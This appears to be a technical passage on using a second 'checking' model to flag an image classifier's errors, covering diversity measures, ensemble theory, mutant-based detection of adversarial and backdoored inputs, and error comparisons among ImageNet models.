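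Probabilities could break the tie, but they can also mislead. Goel and colleagues give an example with two inputs and two classes, A and B, in which the right answers are A and then B. One model gives A probabilities of 90% and 80%, and the other gives it 70% and 60%. Both answer A each time, so κ is 1, while CAPA is only 0.21. They think κ overstates the models' similarity because the models differ in confidence. But κ is the better warning for a detector that compares labels, because such a detector would not raise an alarm on either input. A detector that adds up the differences in probability would do no better, because the total is 0.4 on both inputs. It would flag both the right answer and the wrong one, or neither.

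| Measure | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw disagreement | 16% | 16% | Which model is right |
| Error inconsistency | 12% | 16% | Whether wrong answers match; correction for accuracy |
| Error consistency (κ) | 0.33 | 0.11 | Whether wrong answers match; probabilities |
| Same answer when both are wrong (s) | 0% | 100% | How often both are wrong |
| CAPA, labels only | 0.15 | 0.15 | Whether agreement is on right or wrong answers |

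### Different weights, same behaviour

All of these measures compare the models' outputs. Comparing their weights can mislead, because two networks with very different weights can give identical answers. For example, if the 100 neurons in a layer are reordered and each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, the network does the same arithmetic in a different order. This one layer has more than 10^157 possible orderings, and a position-by-position comparison of weights would treat nearly all of them as very different models.

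Some methods save compute by building an ensemble from many sets of weights drawn from a limited region around one trained model, instead of training each member separately. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Fort and others, which found that such models differ in their weights but remain similar as functions, so their predictions are not diverse enough. A large change to the weights is therefore not evidence that a checking model will catch errors.

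Similar behaviour does not prove that two models work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to two sorting programs that use different algorithms but always produce the same sorted list. Two models that make the same errors on a test set may give different outputs on other inputs.

### When more disagreement only means a weaker model

Many training methods try to make the members of an ensemble more diverse. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested whether this helps. They trained 574 ensembles, most with four networks each, and added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised differences between the members' predictions. Rewarding differences improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks. With larger networks, it made 61% of the ensembles less accurate and made no significant difference to another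 29%. The accuracy of an ensemble of three networks trained on ImageNet fell from 71.5% to 70.2% under the strongest reward.

Abe and colleagues explain that a large network is already right and confident on most inputs. If every member gives the right class nearly all its probability, the only way to make them differ is to make at least one of them less sure or wrong. Adding disagreement only where the members are wrong would require knowing in advance where the errors are. To check this, they tested an ordinary ensemble on the inputs where the diversity-trained ensembles differed most, and found that it classified most of them correctly. A detector built from diversity-trained models would therefore raise many of its extra alarms on inputs that an ordinary ensemble already classifies correctly.

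Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, express the trade-off as an equation. Leaving aside noise in the labels:

expected loss of the ensemble = average bias + average variance − diversity

The loss measures error. Bias is the error of the typical model a training method produces, and variance is how much individual models differ from that typical model. Diversity is how far the members' answers are from their combined answer. Bias and variance usually change when diversity increases, and more diversity lowers the loss only if they stay the same.

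The simplest case is an average of two numerical estimates with squared error as the loss. Suppose a sign is 20 metres away and two models estimate 18 and 24. Their average is 21, with a squared error of 1. The individual squared errors are 4 and 16, or 10 on average, and the diversity term is 9, because each estimate is 3 metres from 21. If the estimates were 14 and 28 instead, diversity would rise by 40 to 49, but the average individual error would also rise by 40, to 50, and the combined estimate would still be off by one metre.

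The equation holds for squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual training loss of classifiers, if the models' answers are combined in a way that matches the loss. Wood and colleagues prove that no equally simple equation exists when the loss counts wrong labels. If three models answer "20", "20" and "70", a majority vote helps when the sign reads "20" and hurts when it reads "70", though the models disagree equally in both cases. The effect of diversity under this loss depends on the correct labels, so no formula based only on the models' answers can predict it.

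Diversity measures can mislead in the same way for a detector. If g's answers in pair 2 are replaced with random choices from the ten labels on a random tenth of inputs, raw disagreement rises from 16% to 23.4%, error inconsistency rises from 16% to 22.6%, and κ falls from 0.11 to 0.07. All three changes suggest a more diverse pair. But the miss rate only falls from 20% to 19%, while the false-alarm rate nearly doubles, from 8.9% to 17%. The defender would have done better to keep the original g and raise extra alarms at random on 5% of the inputs where the models agreed, which also lowers the miss rate to 19% but raises the false-alarm rate only to 13.4%.

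Added disagreement is therefore useful only if it occurs more often on f's errors than on its correct answers, and by enough to beat random alarms. A less accurate checking model can meet this condition if its errors are different enough. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues averaged the outputs of a model with 80.9% accuracy on ImageNet and a model with 75.5% accuracy that was trained on different data with a different method. The combination was 84.9% accurate. This is consistent with Abe and colleagues, who also note that different training data can bring real gains.

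Abe and colleagues also compared over a thousand ensembles of separately trained networks, and found that the best ones combined the most accurate members, which made nearly identical predictions. They conclude that using better and less diverse models is the best way to improve an ensemble. That is sound advice for averaging, but a detector needs some diversity. If g makes the same predictions as f, their average is as accurate as f, but the detector misses every error.

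### What to measure on held-out data

A defender should run both models on labelled inputs that neither saw in training and count the five outcomes in the table for pairs 1 and 2. These counts are enough to calculate every label-based measure in this section except misclassification agreement, which also depends on how the wrong answers are spread over the classes. The figures that matter are the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, and if the detector has a threshold, the defender needs both at several settings. It also helps to count separately the misses on which f was very confident, since f's confidence score can flag many of the other misses without extra computation.

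The reported rates should come from inputs that were not used to choose g or the threshold. If someone tries twenty checking models and keeps the one with the fewest misses, its low miss count on those inputs is probably partly luck.

The figures also need error bars. Klein and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means drawing a new sample of the same size from the test inputs, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the measure. After about a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give the range of uncertainty. In their simulations, the range for κ was still about 0.2 wide with 400 inputs, nearly as large as the gap between pairs 1 and 2. When they applied the method to published comparisons of vision models, many of the reported differences were not statistically significant.

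The precision of the miss rate estimate depends on the number of errors f makes, not on the number of test inputs. With 400 inputs and a 10% error rate, f makes about 40 errors. If the detector misses 8 of them, the true miss rate could be between about 10% and 35%. If it misses none, the true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as about 7% by direct calculation, but bootstrapping gives a range of exactly zero because every resample also contains no misses. To lower the 7% limit to 0.3%, the defender needs about 1,000 errors without a miss, which takes 10,000 labelled inputs if f is wrong on 10% of them and 100,000 if it is wrong on 1%.

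## Mutants: altered copies of one trained model

Mutants are the easiest checking models to make because they need no new data or second architecture. One altered copy of the primary model gives little information, so the defender makes hundreds and runs them on the same input. The share of mutants that label the input differently from the primary model is its label change rate, and the detector raises an alarm when this rate is too high.

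The method works only if mutating the model changes wrong answers more readily than right ones. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, proposed it for catching adversarial inputs. They tested it on very small images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs of ten kinds of things, such as cats, dogs and ships. Their MNIST model, LeNet, classified 98.3% of the test images correctly, and their CIFAR-10 model, GoogLeNet, classified 90.5% correctly.

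### Four mutation operators

A mutation operator is a recipe for altering a network. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the results. In many image classifiers it then passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. Suppose a neuron receives the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and has the weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, so that its total is 0.4. The four operators that Wang and colleagues used could change it like this:

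| Operator | What it does | New weights | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fuzzing | Replaces some weights with random numbers that have the layer's own average and spread | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Weight shuffling | Rearranges the weights within a neuron | 0.1, 0.5, −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Neuron switch | Exchanges the weights of neurons in the same layer | −0.3, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Neuron activation inverse | Multiplies all of a neuron's weights by −1 | −0.5, 0.2, −0.1 | −0.4 |

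Activation inverse is the most drastic of the four for a single neuron. It cuts an output of 0.4 to zero and may activate a neuron whose output was zero. Neuron switch moves the weights on neurons' incoming connections but leaves the outgoing weights in place, so the scores change. Reordering the neurons with both sets of weights would leave the scores unchanged.

The mutation rate is the share of neurons that the operator alters (for Gaussian fuzzing, the share of weights). The MNIST model has 236 neurons, so activation inverse at a rate of 0.05 flips 12 of them. The CIFAR-10 model has 7,914 neurons, so a rate of 0.005 flips 40.

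Some random changes ruin the network, so Wang and colleagues kept only mutants with at least 90% of the original's accuracy on the test images, and collected 500 of them for each operator and rate. This filter still allows many more errors than the original makes. A CIFAR-10 mutant can pass with 81.5% accuracy, making about twice as many errors as the original, and an MNIST mutant can pass with 88.5%, making nearly seven times as many.

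The operators come from mutation testing, an older technique for judging test sets. A programmer plants small faults in a program and checks how many the tests expose. If many faults go unnoticed, the tests are too weak. A 2018 tool called DeepMutation applied this technique to neural networks, and Wang and colleagues took their operators from it. Their detector uses the mutants to assess a single input rather than a set of tests.

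### Label change rates

Wang and colleagues measured label change rates for correctly classified images, for unattacked test images that the model got wrong, and for five kinds of adversarial input. They used the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM); the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W), which searches for a very small change that still causes an error; DeepFool, which moves an image just across the nearest decision boundary; and JSMA, which changes a few pixels a lot. For the fifth kind, they trained a substitute model, attacked it with FGSM, and relied on the resulting images to fool the original model too.

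These are the average rates for activation inverse:

| Inputs | MNIST, mutation rate 0.05 | CIFAR-10, mutation rate 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| Misclassified without an attack | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| FGSM | 54.5% | 27.9% |
| FGSM on a substitute model | 54.0% | 21.7% |
| C&W | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| DeepFool | 50.3% | 47.7% |
| JSMA | 59.1% | 47.8% |

Every kind of wrong answer was several times as fragile as correct answers. The second row is the most useful for a defender who expects no attack, because it shows that mutation can also expose ordinary mistakes.

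Lower mutation rates widened the relative gap. At a rate of 0.01 on MNIST, the average fell to 1.3% for correct answers and was still 47.6% for FGSM. But the C&W average fell to 12.1%, so weaker mutation also gives the detector a smaller signal on the hardest attack.

### The sequential test

Wang and colleagues used the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical method from the 1940s, to decide after each mutant's result whether to stop or continue. This avoids running all 500 mutants on an input when the first few results are conclusive.

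The defender first needs a threshold. Wang and colleagues took the average label change rate of correctly classified inputs and added the margin of error of that average. On CIFAR-10 this gives 5.05% + 0.91% = 5.96%. The test then compares two rates, one slightly above the threshold and one slightly below it. With a margin of a tenth of the threshold, or 0.596 percentage points, they are:

p₀ = 5.96% + 0.596% = 6.556%

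p₁ = 5.96% − 0.596% = 5.364%

If z of the first n mutants change the label, the test calculates how much more likely that result would be under the lower rate than under the higher one:

ratio = [p₁^z × (1 − p₁)^(n − z)] / [p₀^z × (1 − p₀)^(n − z)]

The ratio starts at 1. Each label change multiplies it by 0.818, and each unchanged label multiplies it by about 1.013. With both error bounds set to 0.05, the detector raises an alarm when the ratio falls to 1/19 and accepts the input when it rises to 19.

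If every mutant changes an input's label, the detector raises an alarm after 15 mutants, because 0.818 to the 15th power is just under 1/19. If no mutant changes the label, the detector needs 233 mutants to accept the input. The difference is large because a label change is strong evidence when the expected rate is around 6%, whereas an unchanged label is expected either way. About 16 unchanged labels cancel one label change. If a third of the mutants change the label, the detector raises an alarm after about 50 mutants on average.

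The printed algorithm appears to recalculate the ratio only after a label change. Taken literally, it would never accept an input whose label stayed the same, so the figure of 233 is based on recalculating the ratio after every mutant.

An error bound of 0.05 limits the chance of misjudging whether an input's label change rate is above or below the threshold, provided that the rate is outside the margin. It does not limit the chance of misjudging whether the label is wrong. If a correctly classified image has a label change rate of 10%, the detector will usually judge correctly that the rate is above the threshold and raise a false alarm.

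### Detection and false alarms

The results below are averages over the attacks and the naturally misclassified images, with the threshold calculated as above:

| Operator | MNIST: errors detected | MNIST: false alarms | CIFAR-10: errors detected | CIFAR-10: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation inverse | 96.4% | 10.3% | 90.6% | 26.0% |
| Gaussian fuzzing | 94.9% | 9.2% | 85.5% | 20.7% |
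| Weight shuffling | 91.4% | 7.1% | 74.8% | 18.4% |
| Neuron switch | 83.9% | 5.3% | 56.6% | 15.4% |

The operators that catch more errors also raise more false alarms. Activation inverse needed an average of 74 mutants to judge a misclassified MNIST input and 86 for CIFAR-10, while neuron switch needed 145 and 303. Wang and colleagues recommend activation inverse and Gaussian fuzzing.

False alarms are the main weakness. The primary model gets about 950 of 10,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images wrong. With activation inverse, the detector would raise about 2,350 false alarms on the other 9,050. Even if it caught every error, it would raise about five false alarms for every two errors caught.

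A single separately trained network with the same 90.5% accuracy could not raise that many false alarms, because it would raise one only when its own answer was wrong. Its false-alarm rate cannot exceed 10.5%, and it needs one extra run instead of dozens. But it might miss more errors than the mutants do, and finding out which check is better would require testing it on the same images.

Wang and colleagues tried two and three times the original threshold on CIFAR-10 and found that raising it reduced false alarms, but the detector also caught fewer wrong answers and needed more mutants. They advise a low threshold for safety-critical applications. That is reasonable where alarms cause little disruption, but a car that slowed down for a quarter of the signs it read correctly would be unusable.

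Finding one accurate mutant by activation inverse took 6.2 seconds for MNIST and 16.1 seconds for CIFAR-10, so 500 CIFAR-10 mutants take over two hours. The defender can reuse these mutants for every check. Running one mutant on an image took less than a millisecond, and Wang and colleagues put the whole check at under a tenth of a second on one machine.

All five attacks targeted the primary model or a substitute for it. None was designed to keep the label change rate low, so the detection rates do not apply to an adaptive attacker, who would look for inputs that both the original model and its mutants misclassify.

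### Mutating the input instead

Earlier in 2018, some of the same researchers had altered the image instead of the model. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018) made many slightly different versions of the image. The smallest changes altered the label of a correctly classified MNIST image 0.13% of the time and the label of a C&W input 10.4% of the time. They applied the same kind of sequential test to the results.

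The later work on model mutation compared both methods by AUC, the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms. For these detectors, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong input has a higher label change rate than a randomly chosen right one. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. The CIFAR-10 scores were:

| Wrong inputs | Mutating the model (activation inverse) | Mutating the image |
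|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without an attack | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| FGSM | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| FGSM on a substitute model | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| C&W | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| JSMA | 0.97 | 0.88 |

Model mutation and image alteration were practically equal at catching ordinary mistakes, but model mutation was clearly better against the C&W and JSMA attacks. A defender who only wants to catch ordinary mistakes could keep a single model and alter the image, which avoids the search for accurate mutants.

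### Closeness to the decision boundary

Wang and colleagues attribute the fragility of adversarial inputs to how attackers make them. An attacker who wants to change an image as little as possible stops soon after the image crosses the decision boundary. Mutating the model shifts the boundary slightly, so an image close to it may end up on the other side.

A simple classifier makes the argument precise. Suppose a classifier has only two labels, "20" and "70", and one weight for each pixel. It multiplies the pixels x by the weights, adds up the results to get a score s, and answers "20" if s is positive and "70" if it is negative. Now add a random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The score changes by a random amount with standard deviation σ × ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of the image as a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of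 the squared pixel values). The label changes if the score crosses zero:

label change rate = Φ(−|s| / (σ × ‖x‖))

Φ (phi) is the probability that a standard normal (bell-curve) variable falls below the given value. The label changes for 31% of the mutants if |s| is half of σ × ‖x‖, 2.3% if |s| is twice σ × ‖x‖, and 0.003% if |s| is four times σ × ‖x‖. With a threshold of 5.96%, an input passes if |s| is more than about 1.6 times σ × ‖x‖.

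The formula does not include the correct label, so a wrong answer is exactly as stable as a right answer with the same |s| and image length, and the detector accepts both when |s| is large. In this simple case, the label change rate also gives almost the same information as a confidence score, which grows with |s| and requires no mutants. A deep network is more complicated, so its mutants may reveal something that its confidence score does not. But Wang and colleagues compared model mutation with input mutation and with a detector that combines two other measures, not with the plain confidence score, so their results do not show how much the hundreds of extra runs add to that score.

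The best test of the boundary explanation comes from an experiment on defending networks. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) added a small random number to every weight of a trained network so that the noisy copy might resist attacks made on the original. The C&W attack has a setting for how far past the boundary it pushes an image. At zero, the attack only just succeeds, and the original network got almost every image wrong. The noise raised accuracy by up to 69.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 66.3 on MNIST and 41.4 on German traffic signs. A detector that compared the original with its noisy copy would have raised an alarm on a large share of those images.

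With higher settings, the noisy copy "immediately degraded" to the level of the original. The attacks had a chosen target label, so both networks probably gave the same wrong answer in most cases, which would raise no alarm. Only the depth beyond the boundary changed, while the attack and the amount of noise stayed the same. This is good evidence that mutants detect closeness to the boundary rather than error itself.

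A large change to an image does not necessarily move it far into the wrong region. The same researchers also used Projected Gradient Descent on CIFAR-10, at a strength that made the objects hard for people to recognise. The original model classified 15.8% of the resulting images correctly and the noisy copy 58.6%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 42.8% of them.

On MNIST, the average label change rate was 54.5% for FGSM images and 27.7% for C&W images. Under the simplest version of the explanation, C&W images should change label more often, because C&W makes smaller changes and so should leave images closer to the boundary. The FGSM average also exceeds 50%, which is the limit in the two-label classifier because random noise pushes an image back across the boundary at most half the time. FGSM images may lie where several regions meet, or activation inverse may push the scores in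 one direction. Wang and colleagues did not measure the distances needed to decide between these explanations.

### Errors that every mutant inherits

Errors far from the boundary can occur without an attack. In *Leveraging Model Interpretability and Stability to increase Model Robustness* (Wu, Michel and Briot, 2019), a network labelled a photograph of an orange as "matchstick" with a probability of 99.1%, compared with 99.9% for a real matchstick. If these scores reflect distance from the boundary, mild mutation will leave both labels unchanged.

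Mislabelled training images can systematically produce such confident mistakes. If a network has learned to read faded "20" signs as "70", every mutant starts with the weights that encode this error, and the 90% filter discards mutants that behave too differently from the original. Mutation can damage the wrong association, but it adds no information about the correct one. A network trained on the same images from another seed would share this error, but a mutant also copies the errors that came from the original's random start.

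Mutants therefore probably share more of the primary model's errors than separately trained models do. They can still detect some of these errors, because different random changes move an uncertain answer in different directions. But they miss the errors that the primary model makes confidently, and catching those is the main reason to have a checking model.

### Backdoored inputs are too stable

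A backdoor also produces confident errors. Its trigger has to work on every image, so the attacker trains the network to respond to it strongly. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, found that when the model was mutated, adversarial inputs changed label most often, normal inputs less often, and backdoored inputs least often. A detector that raises an alarm at a high label change rate would therefore miss backdoored inputs.

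Jin and colleagues reversed the test. They mutated the model so strongly that most normal inputs changed label, and flagged inputs whose labels stayed the same. To cover both kinds of attack, they proposed using mild mutation first, to flag inputs whose labels change too easily, and then strong mutation, to flag those whose labels hardly change.

They built backdoors into four models. In the first, a white square of 4 by 4 pixels turned any handwritten digit into a "1", and in the second, a white square triggered errors on German traffic signs. The other two were face recognisers based on the VGG-16 architecture, one with a square as its trigger and the other with a watermark spread across the whole picture. Each stage used 100 mutants, made by adding random noise to the weights of the last few layers, the fully connected ones. The table gives the AUC for each stage and the time per image:

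| Task and trigger | C&W, mild mutation | Backdoor, strong mutation | Time for original alone | Time for mutant check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, square | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.5 ms | 230 ms |
| Traffic signs, square | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.6 ms | 246 ms |
| Faces, square | 0.92 | 0.97 | 7.1 ms | 431 ms |
| Faces, watermark | 0.85 | 0.81 | 7.8 ms | 437 ms |

An AUC of 0.82 on traffic signs means that in 18% of random pairs of one normal and one backdoored sign, the normal sign was more stable. Some normal signs are evidently so clear that strong mutation barely affects them, and the reversed test will flag them. A defender who runs both stages will get false alarms on both the most ambiguous normal inputs and the clearest ones.

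The right mutation strength differed between models, and Jin and colleagues found it by trial. Normal inputs keep their labels and raise false alarms if the mutation is too weak, while backdoored inputs also change label and go undetected if it is too strong. A defender can check for false alarms using normal images, but cannot check for missed backdoored inputs without examples of the backdoor.

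Mutation was also not the best of the methods they compared. Kernel density estimation runs only the original model and measures how closely the activity in its last hidden layer resembles that of normal images with the same label. It reached AUCs of 0.99 or more for backdoored inputs on the three models with square triggers, and took 2.7 ms on digits. It did worse than mutation on the watermark, with an AUC of 0.71 against mutation's 0.81. A checking model trained on separately collected data would avoid having to choose a mutation strength, because it should not have learned to respond to the trigger.

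### Dropout and weight noise

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's neurons. Engineers commonly use it during training, but a defender can leave it on afterwards and run the same input many times. Each run then uses a slightly different network, so the defender can create mutants at run time without storing them or checking their accuracy first.

The evidence slightly favours stored mutants over dropout for detecting adversarial inputs. Wang and colleagues compared mutants made by activation inverse with an earlier detector that combined dropout with density estimation. The mutants had the higher AUC in five of six comparisons, most clearly for FGSM on CIFAR-10 (0.90 against 0.72). The exception was C&W on MNIST. The comparison does not isolate the effect of dropout, because density estimation contributed to the earlier detector's score.

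Jin and colleagues replaced weight noise with dropout in their backdoor test. The dropout version separated backdoored from normal inputs on the traffic signs and faces but failed on the handwritten digits. They explain that the digit network is so small that only a few of its neurons carry the backdoor. Dropout often switches those neurons off, and the backdoored inputs then change label as readily as normal ones. In a large network, enough of the backdoor survives for the label to stay the same.

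Researchers use the name "Gaussian fuzzing" for different changes. Wang and colleagues replace a few weights, while Jin and colleagues add noise only in the fully connected layers. The tool DeepMutation++ multiplies chosen weights by a random factor close to 1. A threshold or mutation rate from one version therefore has no meaning for another.

A defender could also combine the noisy copies by majority vote, but a vote tends to cancel the differences that make them useful. Under a medium-strength Projected Gradient Descent attack on CIFAR-10, *Breaking Transferability* reports 43.5% accuracy for the original model, 77.5% for a single noisy copy and 67.3% for a vote of ten. This is probably because the copies' random changes point in different directions, so the majority behaves more like the original than any single copy does. However, the vote held up better than a single copy against C&W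 attacks that went further past the decision boundary. The label change rate avoids the loss from voting because it counts how many copies give a different label from the original.

### Tests on larger networks

Most of the evidence comes from small images and from networks that were already old when researchers mutated them. *RAID* (2020) compared its own detector of adversarial inputs with activation inverse and other methods, but again on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The face recognisers of Jin and colleagues were a harder test, with 83 people to distinguish in images of 224 by 224 pixels. The method still worked on them but less well, with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.92 for C&W inputs, compared with 0.98 for handwritten digits.

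Wu and colleagues tested the label change rate on ordinary mistakes, without an attacker, and used a simple threshold instead of the sequential test. They used InceptionV3, a network from 2015, on photographs from 50 and 100 ImageNet classes, where it classified 93.0% and 88.9% of the test images correctly. They also used a smaller network, ResNet20, on CIFAR-10.

Their own detector split the primary model's score for the winning class into the contributions of the network's individual feature detectors (2,048 in the last convolutional layer of InceptionV3). It passed these contributions to a small second network, which they had trained to distinguish the pattern of a right answer from that of a wrong one. For the orange, the feature detectors that usually respond to matchsticks contributed much less than they do for a real matchstick.

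This detector was faster than the mutants and usually better at finding errors. Its AUC was 0.94 on the images held back for tuning in one of the ImageNet subsets. Combining it with the label change rate worked better than either method alone, so the mutants added some information about ordinary mistakes. However, the second network must be trained on labelled examples of the primary model's errors, whereas a mutant detector needs only a threshold based on normal inputs.

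### More stable and more realistic mutants

Later work has mostly gone back to using mutants for their original purpose, judging test sets. Its measurements still matter for a detector because they show how much two mutants made the same way can differ.

In *MUFF*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) used the tool DeepMutation++ to make two mutants of the same MNIST network with activation inverse. The mutants' accuracies differed by 44 percentage points, so at most one could have passed the 90% filter. When they made 20 mutants of one network with the tool's standard settings, some mutants were right and others wrong on 99.97% of the training images. With Gaussian fuzzing, the figure was 0.28%.

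The low figure for Gaussian fuzzing means few false alarms, because the network gets nearly all its training images right and the mutants rarely change its answers on them. But a detector also needs the mutants to change the network's wrong answers, and the figure doesn't measure how often they would.

Kim and colleagues also measured how many mutants are needed to reliably estimate their average performance. For networks that estimate gaze direction or steering angle, even 100 mutants were too few in most settings. A defender should therefore set the threshold for the exact batch of mutants that will run in the system, and set it again after replacing the batch.

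Their tool, MuFF, makes gentler changes. It reduces chosen weights by a fraction λ (lambda):

new weight = old weight × (1 − λ)

With λ between 0 and 1, a weight can shrink to zero but not change sign, whereas activation inverse flips the sign of every weight it changes. MuFF searches for a λ that makes the drop in accuracy just large enough to be statistically clear. Across four tasks, 20 mutants with reduced weights gave a mix of right and wrong answers on an average of 13.6% of training inputs, compared with 28.2% for mutants made by Gaussian fuzzing. A defender could use a similar search, rather than trial and error, to find the strongest mutation that keeps false alarms within a set limit.

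Another criticism is that random changes to weights do not resemble real faults. DeepCrime, a 2021 tool, plants faults that developers have made, such as wrong labels or too few rounds of training, and retrains the network from scratch. Its mutants are therefore separately trained models and do not inherit the original's weights. Kim and colleagues needed an average of 5.7 hours to make one DeepCrime mutant, which consists of 20 trained networks, compared with under six minutes for MuFF and 23 seconds for DeepMutation++.

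In *TensorMutation*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) try to reproduce the effect of retraining without retraining each new network. They collected 25,252 pairs of networks, each an original and a copy that DeepCrime had retrained with a planted fault. They then trained another neural network on these pairs to predict how a given fault would change the weights. It can apply the predicted changes to a network that was not in its training data.

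The evaluation compared the mutants with real faults in 12 programs by measuring the overlap between the test inputs on which each failed, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical failures). The median was 0.181 for TensorMutation, 0.130 for DeepCrime, 0.117 for random weight changes of the same size as TensorMutation's and 0.058 for DeepMutation++. TensorMutation's advantage was statistically significant only over DeepMutation++, so the comparison with random changes does not establish that the learned direction of the change matters. All the networks were small classifiers of the simplest type, without the convolutional layers that image classifiers normally use.

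If the approach worked for larger networks, a defender could make checking models that behave as if they had been trained differently, and doing so would take little more work than making a mutant. These models might correct some of the errors that came from the original's particular training, but not those that came from mislabelled images. Neither MuFF nor TensorMutation has shown this, because their tests measured how well the mutants expose weak test sets or imitate faults.

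## Models with different architectures and training methods

A checking model trained from scratch inherits none of the primary model's weights. The defender keeps the task and the list of labels fixed and decides how much else to change.

### What a defender can change

The smallest change is a new random seed, which mainly affects the labels of images close to a decision boundary.

Hyperparameters are the settings of the training procedure. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, and label smoothing discourages the model from putting all its probability on one label. These settings affect how closely a network fits odd or mislabelled training images, so changing them may change some of its errors. But the network still does the same kind of arithmetic on the same images, so most of its errors will probably remain.

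Models with different architectures process the same image differently. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and combines their results layer by layer, starting with local details such as edges. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and can relate any patch to any other from its first layer. If dirt covers part of a "20" sign, the two networks may rely on different visible features, so one may read the sign correctly when the other misreads it.

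The training objective is the quantity that training improves. Supervised learning rewards a network for labelling images correctly, so the network can ignore anything that doesn't help separate the classes. Contrastive learning rewards it for matching things that belong together. SimCLR, for example, makes two altered versions of each photograph and trains the network to give them similar internal representations, distinct from those of other photographs. CLIP and ALIGN match photographs with their captions. A network trained contrastively may pick up features that a supervised network ignores.

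### Comparing 82 ImageNet models

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested how much each change matters. They compared 82 models with a base model, ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet with supervised learning. Fifty-one had different hyperparameters, 17 had a different architecture, two had a different training objective, and 12 had different training data, usually far more of it. Most comparisons covered only models with 74% to 78% accuracy.

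The table shows seven of the pairs, with their error inconsistency (the share of images on which exactly one model is right) and the accuracy of their combined output.

| Model paired with ResNet-50 | What differs | Its accuracy | Error inconsistency | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Starting weights | 76.2% | 8.5% | 77.3% |
| ResNet-50, strong label smoothing | Hyperparameters | 75.5% | 10.3% | 77.3% |
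| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture (convolutional) | 76.9% | 11.4% | 78.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture (transformer) | 74.6% | 14.7% | 78.9% |
| SimCLR | Objective | 75.6% | 12.8% | 78.4% |
| CLIP-S | Objective and data | 75.7% | 16.9% | 80.4% |
| ALIGN-ZS | Objective and data | 75.5% | 23.0% | 83.4% |

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues conclude that error inconsistency rises in the order of their categories, from starting weights through hyperparameters, architecture and objective to data. The first and last categories are well separated, but the middle ones are not. Only two models in the accuracy range were trained with a different objective, SimCLR, with an error inconsistency of 12.8%, and a small transformer trained to imitate another model, with 12.5%. Both have lower error inconsistency than ViT-B/16, which differs from ResNet-50 only in architecture and the hyperparameters that suit it.

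The architecture category also covers very different cases. Its 16 convolutional networks range from 10.3% to 12.7%, and MobileNet-V2, at the low end, differs from ResNet-50 no more than a ResNet-50 trained with strong label smoothing does. The only transformer in the category reaches 14.7%. A defender who wants a different architecture should therefore choose a different kind of network rather than another convolutional one. These figures don't show whether an attack on one kind also fools the other.

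ALIGN-ZS, the most different model, learned from captioned photographs with a contrastive objective. "ZS" stands for zero-shot: the model compares a photograph with the written names of the classes and was not trained on ImageNet's labels. Because three things changed at once, the results cannot show which one matters most. Larger data alone did little in one case, as ViT-S/16, a transformer with supervised training on a larger version of ImageNet, has an error inconsistency of only 12.5%.

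The combination of ResNet-50 and ALIGN-ZS is the study's best-known result. Neither model is right on more than 76.5% of images, yet together they reach 83.4%. (The study gives ResNet-50's accuracy as 76.5% in one place and 76.2% in another. The calculations below use 76.2%.)

### What the figures imply for alarms

The study measured combined accuracy and did not measure alarms, but the formula for error inconsistency also gives c, the share of images that both models get wrong. With ResNet-50 as the primary model and ALIGN-ZS as the checking model, c is (23.8% + 24.5% − 23.0%) / 2, or 12.7% of all images. Only the primary model is wrong on another 11.1%, and the detector catches all of those errors. Only the checking model is wrong on 11.8%, and all of those are false alarms.

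The study does not report how often both models give the same wrong label, so the miss rate can be anything from zero to c divided by the primary model's error rate:

| Checking model | Both wrong | Highest possible miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, new starting weights | 19.6% | 82% | 5.6% |
| ResNet-50, strong label smoothing | 19.0% | 80% | 7.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 17.8% | 75% | 7.0% |
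| ViT-B/16 | 17.3% | 73% | 10.7% |
| SimCLR | 17.7% | 74% | 8.8% |
| CLIP-S | 15.6% | 66% | 11.4% |
| ALIGN-ZS | 12.7% | 53% | 15.5% |

A second ResNet-50 trained from a new seed guarantees that the detector catches 18% of the primary model's errors, and ALIGN-ZS guarantees 47%. ALIGN-ZS raises nearly three times as many false alarms, but it still does better than adding random alarms. If the defender kept the second ResNet-50 and added random alarms until the false-alarm rate matched ALIGN-ZS's 15.5%, the guaranteed catches would rise only to about 27%.

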